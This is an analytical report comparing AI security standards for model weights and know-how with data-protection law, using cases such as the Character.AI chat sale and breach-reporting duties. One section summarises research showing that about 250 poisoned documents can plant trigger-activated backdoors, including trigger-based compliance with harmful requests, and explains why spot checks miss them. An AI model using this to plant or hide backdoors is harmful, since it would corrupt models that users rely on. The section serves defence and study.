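The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft builds on the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. It acknowledges contributions from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not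 necessarily endorse all of it.

The controls fall into ten families: access control, configuration management, device identification, physical protection, programme management, personnel, acquisition, supply chain, communications protection and system integrity. The group mainly has in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and would use its best model mostly internally. The company would run a network with no outside connections, in which "Weight Enclaves" would hold the weights and run only software that the company has tested and signed.

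Central storage comes first because the other controls depend on it. A company that doesn't know how many copies of its weights exist cannot monitor who opens them. Once the weights are in a few known places, the company can also replace direct access with a narrow interface that lets researchers query the model or run approved experiments without being able to copy the weights.

Two-person approval protects against a single corrupt or compromised employee. The draft's control AC-3(2) requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the group with the highest clearance. A company can enforce this by splitting a decryption key so that neither person can use it alone. The rule fails if the two collude, so the NIST catalogue suggests rotating the pairs. Requiring two people also slows work down, which helps to explain why RAND's experts disagreed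 about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the weights are so large. Under control SC-7(10), hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder has taken over every computer inside. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabit per second. Copying them out would take about six months, but the same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, plenty for a research team. A public chatbot with millions of users needs far more capacity, and at ten gigabits per second the weights could be copied out in under half an hour.

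This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Both views are reasonable if the first group had internal research in mind and the second a public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. They also acknowledge that companies might be unable to train one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

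A bandwidth cap designed to stop the theft of model weights does almost nothing to protect personal data. Over a one-megabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy a biopsy letter in a fraction of a second and a million chats of five kilobytes each in about 11 hours. Protecting chats requires other measures, such as keeping fewer of them and limiting who can search them.

Confidential computing protects data while the model is using it, when the data would normally be unencrypted. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before sending anything, the data's owner can demand a cryptographic proof, called attestation, that the chip is genuine and running approved software. Of the controls described here, confidential computing offers users the most, because it could protect the biopsy letter as well as the weights while the model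 reads the letter.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of the protection, and commercial products are generally not designed to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

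Staff vetting addresses the risk from people who have legitimate access. The draft sorts every job into five tiers by how close it is to the weights and critical systems. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company interviews staff in the top two tiers and their referees, and rescreens people in the highest tier every 13 months. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts. Vetting reduces employees' privacy and may still not work, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can detect a foreign state's agents without government help.

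The group's list of assets is wider than RAND's. It includes research software and the model's inputs and outputs, because an attacker could use inputs to poison a model and outputs to copy its abilities. Under control AC-4, all external data, including training data, must stay in a physically separate staging area until the company has screened it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. According to the draft, nobody can yet detect such content reliably when the attacker is sophisticated.

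### Securing know-how

A rival might prefer knowing how a developer made its weights to having the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, extends RAND's scale to this knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are a large part of a developer's lead. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

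A stolen model works immediately but will become outdated, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before it was published could have made all their later models more useful.

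Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large, but insights lack this protection. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few lines of code or a remark at a party, and they also exist in documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Most of the 44 attack vectors in the report come from the earlier report, but six are new, including shoulder surfing, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and the risk from former employees. The twenty AI and security specialists who took part in the study considered human contact the most serious threat. They also rated several routes, such as misconfigured systems and exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. One such mistake was leaving the spreadsheet of approved and banned websites in an open Google Drive folder.

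The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five classes of attacker and apply on top of security for the weights:

- **ISL1** adds little to ordinary good practice, such as software that detects intrusions on important devices.
- **ISL2** shares sensitive research only with teams that need it, and sets procedures for departing staff.
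- **ISL3** creates formal compartments with their own access lists, bans personal devices for AI research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour.
- **ISL4** separates compartments cryptographically, shields rooms against eavesdropping and restricts international travel.
- **ISL5** ends remote work on the protected insights and allows nobody to work in more than one top compartment. Its benchmark even lists living quarters on site.

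These last two levels would change researchers' working lives. The specialists mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but not on whether any particular insight was worth the cost. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought physical measures such as soundproofing were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide whether the protection is worth the cost. A developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

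The report's definition excludes raw datasets but includes new methods of cleaning and curating data. Under this framework, new methods of preparing a training corpus are therefore secrets worth protecting, but the corpus itself is not covered, even if it contains millions of people's personal details.

### What developers have committed to

RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft are not binding. Developers' obligations come from their own published policies and recent laws, which are mostly less specific.

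Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it recommends that all developers reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it would hold itself to a similar standard if it were clearly ahead of every competitor.

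In an amended filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. The policy therefore recommends SL4 for models like Anthropic's, but the company has not promised to achieve it.

The policy gives few details of the controls, but Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history lists more in a non-binding plan from October 2024. The company planned to replace standing access to weights with temporary access, and to require a justification, a hardware security key and a colleague's approval each time. It also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. According to the same page, in May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to address. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including senior researchers, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not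 equivalent.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted some of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out its safety goals, partly to keep attackers from learning too much about its defences. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the public then has to rely on whichever outside reviewers the company admits.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aligned its recommended protections against weight theft with RAND's security levels. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework linked stricter security controls to models that reach a capability level it calls "High".

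Legislators have followed the companies' emphasis on weights. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe a security level. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York law also requires a published safety framework.

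Anthropic (2026) proposes further legislation that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The proposal is better on this point, because a stolen model could do damage long after the theft, when the developer can no longer recover the copies.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter, published in 2025, must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand, and protect unreleased weights accordingly. The chapter exempts a model from these security duties if a more capable one is already available for anyone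 to download. RAND similarly excludes openly released models, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. The GDPR, by contrast, still protects personal data after it becomes public.

| Text | Force | What it mainly secures | Training data | User data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | Advice | Weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) | Advice | Methods and know-how | Curation methods only; raw datasets excluded | Out of scope |
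| Thiergart and colleagues (2026) | Voluntary draft standard | Weights, research software, model inputs and outputs | Screened for attacks on the model | Only as model inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Voluntary company policy | Weights | Not listed as an asset to guard | Not listed as an asset to guard |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Unreleased weights | Not in the security duty | Not in the security duty |
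| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act | Unreleased weights and infrastructure | No separate duty of secrecy | No separate duty of secrecy |

Developers may still protect chats where the last two columns have gaps. Many basic controls, such as multifactor login and network monitoring, protect everything on the company's systems, and the GDPR separately requires security for personal data. But readers will learn little from a developer's frontier safety framework about how well the developer protects its users' conversations.

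None of these security provisions requires a developer to show that it obtained its data lawfully. Suppose a company buys 100,000 medical records from a broker and wants to train a model on them inside an SL5 network. The company would hold the records in the staging area and check them for hidden attacks. If it found none, it could move them inside, even if the patients had never agreed to the sale.

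The same is true of what the company does with the records afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an employee with legitimate access as a threat if that employee passes insights to an unauthorised party. The company decides who is authorised, so if its managers approve a new use of the medical records, the security team has no reason to treat that use as an attack.

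## How the two regimes differ, tested on hard cases

The patients in the medical records example would have good reason to complain even if the security team did everything right, because the two regimes have different purposes. Most of their other differences follow from this one.

| | Data protection and data governance | Security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the company hold this data and use it for this purpose? | Can anyone read, copy or alter this asset without permission? |
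| Whom the rules protect | People in the data; also suppliers whose contracts limit its use | The asset's owner; also people whom a thief could harm with it |
| Presumed threat | The company that holds the data | An intruder, or an insider who breaks the company's rules |
| What counts as failure | Use without a lawful basis, for a new purpose or for too long, even if nothing leaks | Unauthorised access, copying or change, even if the data concerns nobody |
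| Remedy | Stop the use, inform people, delete the data and sometimes the model | Shut the intruder out, repair the weakness, restore what the intruder altered |
| Attitude to time | Delete the data once the purpose ends | Guard the asset for as long as it has value |

Security teams enforce the company's own decisions about who may use an asset. Data protection law treats those decisions as a possible source of harm, so the company has to justify each purpose for which it uses personal data.

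When a company's reason for keeping a dataset expires, nothing in its systems changes, so keeping the data too long triggers no alert. A regulator can order a company that misuses data to delete it, but a thief is usually out of reach, so security teams put most of their effort into prevention.

US regulators have ordered companies to delete models as well as data. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites two orders by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A 2022 order required WW International and Kurbo to destroy certain children's data and any models built with personal information that the Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. The other required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy models built with its users' biometric information. Both orders concerned how the companies had obtained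 and used the data, not a break-in.

Security staff also favour deleting old chats, because deleted data can't be stolen. They would not suggest deleting model weights or the access logs that help them trace an intruder. Companies sometimes offer to guard data instead of deleting it. In Canada, for example, OpenAI promised strong controls on the old training datasets it keeps as a scientific record.

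### Whether good security is enough for privacy

A company that answers a question about privacy by describing its encryption relies on an argument like this:

1. People lose privacy when somebody reads or uses information about them without good reason.
2. Only outsiders who break in and employees who break the rules do this.
3. Good security stops both groups.
4. So good security is enough to protect privacy.

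The argument would fail even if the security were perfect, because employees who follow the rules can also use people's information without good reason, and may do so on the company's instructions. Canadian regulators objected that OpenAI's collection of training data was overbroad, not that the data had been stolen. British Columbia and Alberta would still have found that OpenAI lacked consent if it had kept its scraped text on an SL5 network from the start.

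Human review of chats is a harder case, because the company obtained the chats from its own users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors' ratings help train the chatbot to give better answers, for example by flattering users less. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarises what the user wanted and then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. Contractors do not see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's earlier chats, sometimes including a location.

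OpenAI first runs each conversation through its filter for personal details. The company told 404 Media that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", especially in short conversations.

Security controls would not flag the contractors' access to the chats. The contractors have accounts, so the system lets them in, and a log would record each visit as permitted. Encryption keeps the chats from people without a key, but OpenAI gives the contractors access.

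One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations, and in some of the chats users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication it pointed to a page on its website where it says humans may review content to "improve model performance". That page is a partial defence against the complaint that users did not expect this, but few people will have read it, and IBTimes Australia adds that OpenAI's website mostly discusses human review in connection with safety and rule-breaking.

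OpenAI cannot pass the duty to inform people on to the firms that recruit the reviewers. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has to tell people about it (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

Users have some choice, because the setting that controls training on their chats also controls this review. But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that turning it off does not withdraw chats OpenAI has already selected. Anthropic also has people review chats to improve its models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, it does so only for users who have the training setting on.

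The public learned the details because somebody leaked internal documents and real prompts to a reporter. From a security standpoint, the leak was the failure. Stricter controls on OpenAI's contractors might have prevented it, but users would then know less about who reads their chats.

Good security should arguably enforce users' wishes as well as managers', and engineers can build a system that does. It could show reviewers only the chats of people who had agreed to human review. But someone must first decide that reviewers need the user's agreement, and what counts as agreement. If the company treats an unchanged default setting as agreement, the system will also show reviewers the chats of everyone who never opened the settings page.

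### Whether privacy compliance is enough for security

The reverse claim has a better starting point, because the GDPR itself requires security for personal data. The argument would run as follows:

1. Data protection law requires a company to secure the personal data it holds.
2. Everything the company needs to secure contains personal data.
3. Security that is good enough for the people in the data is good enough for the asset.
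4. So a company that complies with data protection law is secure enough.

Some things worth stealing contain no personal data. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the genomes of bacteria and of the viruses that infect them. Neither the genomes nor the resulting weights relate to a living person, so the developer could leave the weights on a server without a password and not breach the GDPR. If a rival copied them, the developer would lose the benefit of months of work and millions of dollars in computing, but no personal data breach would have occurred. The same is true if an employee describes a new training method to a competitor.

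Security that is adequate for the people in the data may also be too weak to protect the asset. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk to people. If the only personal data a powerful model had memorised were ten business email addresses, the risk to those ten people would justify modest precautions. These would hardly delay a foreign state that wanted the model for its ability to find flaws in software.

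Complying with data protection rules helps security somewhat, because a company that deletes chats on time leaves less for a thief to take, but deleting chats doesn't protect the model's weights.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users of Character.AI talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters, and some have confided in them as they would in a therapist. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its models, training datasets and users' conversations up for sale. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The sale would also have included IP addresses and, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide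 and Self-Harm*, the risk scores the company gave to users it flagged.

A hacker who copied these files would be committing a crime, but a buyer would receive them from the company that holds them, with a court's approval.

The proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was set up in Delaware one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". In it, Character.AI made promises about user consent and age checks, but these would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety for the period afterwards.

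Forty-two attorneys general opposed these terms in a filing on 20 November. They objected that the buyer would not have to honour Character.AI's privacy commitments or users' deletion requests, and could resell the data. They asked the court to at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. According to Jones, this request also covered the models trained on such data.

Character.AI had told its users different things about what it could do with their data. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes a policy that let the company disclose information in a "sale of company assets" and a separate notice that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". According to a Justice Department filing cited in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale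 of Character.AI chats* (2026), the chatbot also told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without permission. A manager may not have approved that statement, but it came from the company's own product and affected what users could reasonably expect.

The judge ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the judge chose the narrower remit the company proposed over the broader one state attorneys general wanted.

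The terms improved after the auction. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth about $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Character.AI announced that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The company argues in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the buyer will run the platform and needs the data so that existing users can keep their accounts. The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

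The company has a point, since someone who has talked to the same character for two years may want to keep the history, and a buyer that runs the same service uses the chats for much the same purpose. But a promise to continue the service does not prevent the buyer from also using the chats for something else. Unless the final contract is stricter than the November version, adults will depend on the conditions the judge sets.

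Buyers have resisted asking for consent before. When the US bookseller Borders went bankrupt, an ombudsman recommended that customers opt in before Barnes & Noble received their data. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", according to Crowell & Moring. So buyers are paying partly for the data of people who would have refused or not answered.

Excluding minors' accounts largely removes the most serious objection. The 2.1 million figure covers only people who gave an age under 18 when they registered, so the accounts of children who gave a false age would move with the adults' accounts unless the company's age checks had caught them.

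If Character.AI trained its models on children's chats, leaving the chats out of the sale does not remove what the models learned from them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, without verifiable parental consent for children under 13. There may be records that could test this allegation. Jones notes that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied, and wants the court to pause the sale until somebody has reviewed them. That seems reasonable, because checking is easier while the records and the models are still before one judge.

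None of these objections concerns security. The attorneys general would raise them even if Smirks and Pangs moved the chats over an encrypted connection to a well-guarded server and logged every access.

### Two disputes over unpublished research

Researchers also give AI companies another kind of sensitive text, their unpublished work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Some 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzymes as ones his group had studied for four years and nicknamed "jumbotrons". Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with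 Claude, and he feared that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The statement about training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which allow it to train on chats when the training setting is on. Anthropic may have meant only the model that carried out the search, but the quote does not make this clear.

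Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of theft, and in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he cannot show that the company deliberately took the work. He thinks it more likely that scientists' prior knowledge and direction shaped the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's biologists could also have heard of the enzymes without anyone opening a chat. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 that covered these enzymes, among others, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about them.

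The other dispute is over mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

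Data protection law offers little help in either case. A viral gene or a method of proof is not information about a living person, although the chats are linked to a person's account. Protection for the researchers' ideas depends on data governance, meaning the company's terms, the user's settings and whether the company followed both.

Access logs would show whether any of Anthropic's biologists opened Mestre's chats, but they would show much less about training. A training program reads a huge number of conversations under its own authorised account, and a log entry does not show what the model learned. Encryption does not help because the company holds the keys. If OpenAI learned of Buckmaster's method from a conversation, there may be no log at all.

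Other evidence could settle more:

- **Dates.** A model cannot have learned from a chat sent after its training data was final. If OpenAI fixed its data more than two months before the proof, that would rule out training on Buckmaster's recent prompts, though not on any earlier ones.
- **The agents' instructions.** These would show what the scientists already knew and where an idea first appeared. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of the type of enzyme they wanted, but did not publish their exact prompts.
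- **The training data.** An independent auditor could search it for passages from Mestre's drafts. Finding none would be reassuring only if the auditor could confirm that the dataset was complete.
- **The model's own knowledge.** Testers could cut the model off from the databases and the web and ask it for details that appear only in the unpublished drafts. A correct answer would be strong evidence of training on them. A wrong answer would prove little, since a model can make use of an idea without being able to recite it.
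- **A repeat of the search.** Anthropic could run the same search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model found the enzymes, the drafts were not necessary for the discovery. If it failed, the reason might simply be that older models are weaker.

Buckmaster's main claim, that OpenAI heard about the method, needs more ordinary evidence, such as dated internal messages and accounts from the people involved. In both disputes the company holds most of the evidence and has security reasons not to publish it, because prompts and training data can reveal its methods to competitors. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the material without exposing it. For now, Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to other companies' models, which protects his future work only if those companies keep their promises about training.

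## Where the two regimes overlap: data security, poisoned data and breach reports

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with security measures "appropriate to the risk". GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing* reproduces the text, which gives examples that security engineers would recognise, such as encryption, pseudonymisation and the ability to restore data after an incident.

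Article 32 lets a company take account of cost and the state of the art, so it does not demand perfect security. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the company has to prove that its security was adequate. Test results and access records, which a security team keeps to catch intruders, therefore also serve as the company's evidence before a data protection authority.

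### Two measures of risk

Article 32 measures risk by what could happen to the people the data describes, such as fraud, discrimination or embarrassment. Frameworks like RAND's start from what an attacker could do with a stolen model. The two approaches can require different protection for the same files.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 transcripts from a cancer helpline and pays oncologists to score the advice in each one. If scoring takes 15 minutes per transcript and an oncologist charges $200 an hour, the scoring costs $1 million.

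Under Article 32, the main danger is that somebody recognises a caller. A contractor with a login could search for his ex-wife without any hacking skill. The developer should therefore replace names with codes, let very few people search the transcripts, log each search, and delete the transcripts when it no longer needs them. A team worried about model theft would see much less to protect. Nobody could rebuild the model from the transcripts, and a rival who stole them would save at most the $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

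If the developer replaces the callers with invented patients, removes the oncologists' names and keeps the scores, Article 32 no longer applies because the file contains no personal data. The file is still worth about as much to a rival. A developer therefore has to assess each dataset separately for risk to the people in it and for value to a rival, because a low result on one assessment does not predict the result on the other.

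### Poisoned training data

Article 32 also covers integrity, which means protecting personal data from unauthorized changes. Security controls have the same aim for all data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Security teams see this as tampering, while data governance teams see it as a data quality problem.

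Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to try to create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger.

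The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. They took a rise of 50 as a sign of noticeably worse text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

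A backdoor that produces gibberish is harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small for a modern model. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. In another test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The experiments contradict the idea that larger models are safer because the poison is more diluted, but they do not establish that 250 documents could plant something dangerous in a frontier model that has gone through months of further training.

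Spot checks of the kind the EDPB recommends for accuracy can find widespread errors, but they will nearly always miss an attack this small. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. About one in a million of those documents was poisoned, so a developer that inspected 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

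Access controls would also miss an attacker who publishes poisoned pages on a website and waits for a crawler, because the developer's own software collects the pages and nobody has to break in. Data governance is the better defence. A developer that knows where each document came from can avoid sources that anyone can edit, look for clusters of unusual pages and remove everything from a source that proves bad. Vetting and access controls are more useful for fine-tuning data, which often comes from outside contractors, because an attacker could infiltrate the contractor, as Souly and colleagues point out.

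Poisoning can also harm people directly. If someone planted hundreds of pages falsely accusing a surgeon of malpractice, and a model repeated the accusation, the surgeon could complain under the GDPR's accuracy principle while the security team looked for the source. Planted gibberish breaches no data protection rule because it isn't about any person.

Governments have given advice on these risks. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It concentrates on the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, the gradual change that makes incoming data differ from what a model learned from. It recommends that organisations:

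- use reliable sources and keep a record of where data came from;
- check data with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, and use digital signatures to confirm who made each revision;
- classify data by sensitivity, restrict access and encrypt it;
- use privacy techniques such as masking personal details;
- erase storage devices securely before reusing or discarding them, and reassess the risks regularly.

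Much of this list could come from a data protection authority, and a company that followed it would go some way towards meeting Article 32. But it is only advice, and no developer has to follow it. Hashes also offer limited protection for datasets that are lists of web addresses. A hash lets a developer check that a page has not changed since the dataset's curator saw it, but if the page was already poisoned by then, the hash will match and the poisoned data will go into the training set.

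### One intruder, two kinds of loss

The two regimes also overlap on breach reports. Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer with headquarters in San Francisco and a European office in Dublin, and copies the weights of its best model and a month of consumer chats, including the biopsy letter. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its security team confirms what the intruder took.

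Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the company must notify the data protection authority, in this case Ireland's, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The EDPB takes "aware" to mean reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The only exemption is for breaches unlikely to put people at risk, and a breach involving a month of readable chats would not qualify. The report must describe the breach and its likely consequences, estimate how many people it affects, and set out what the company is doing about it. The company may send the details in stages, and if it misses the deadline it must explain why.

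Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people as well if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It must do so "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline in hours. If the company had encrypted the logs and the intruder had not obtained the key, it would not have to tell them. Otherwise the woman who uploaded the letter should get a message soon. Her brother has the same right, but the company has no address for him. He may learn of the theft from a public announcement, which Article 34 allows when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort.

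Business accounts add a step to breach reporting. If the logs also included text from the hospital's account, the developer, as processor, would have to alert the hospital without undue delay. The hospital would then decide whether to notify the authority and its patients.

Whether stolen weights alone amount to a personal data breach depends on whether weights are personal data, which is disputed. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code of Practice separately requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights, within five days. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident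 Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, but it would probably not apply on that Monday, since nobody has yet died or been injured. The reporting section, as published by CounselStack, also requires disclosure within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this does not cover the theft either, because a theft that has not yet hurt anybody is not a critical safety incident. The state might therefore not learn of the theft until somebody had used the stolen model to hurt people.

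| Rule | Whom the company tells | Deadline in this case | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Irish data protection authority | Thursday, 9 a.m. | The chats |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Users and other people in the chats | Without undue delay | The chats, if the risk to people is high |
| Code of Practice | AI Office | Saturday | The weights |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | None yet; 15 days after discovery if the theft leads to death or injury | The weights |

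US state laws on data breaches may also require notices to users, depending on what the logs contain.

Each report requires different information. The Irish authority wants to know whose conversations the intruder has and how the company will protect those people. The AI Office wants the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The California form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The same few engineers can answer all these questions, and during the first week they are also trying to get the intruder out of the network. Both European rules allow for this by accepting incomplete first reports. The Code's approach, as act legal summarises it, is a duty to report what is known and note what is missing.

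Of the four rules in the table, only Article 34 obliges the company to tell anyone outside government. California exempts its reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. If the intruder had taken the weights but not the chats, the public might never learn of a theft that could affect far more people than the company's users. Some secrecy is justified because an announcement could show other attackers which weakness to try. But a company also has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and in this case none of the four rules would require it to tell the public.

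### The proposed 96-hour deadline

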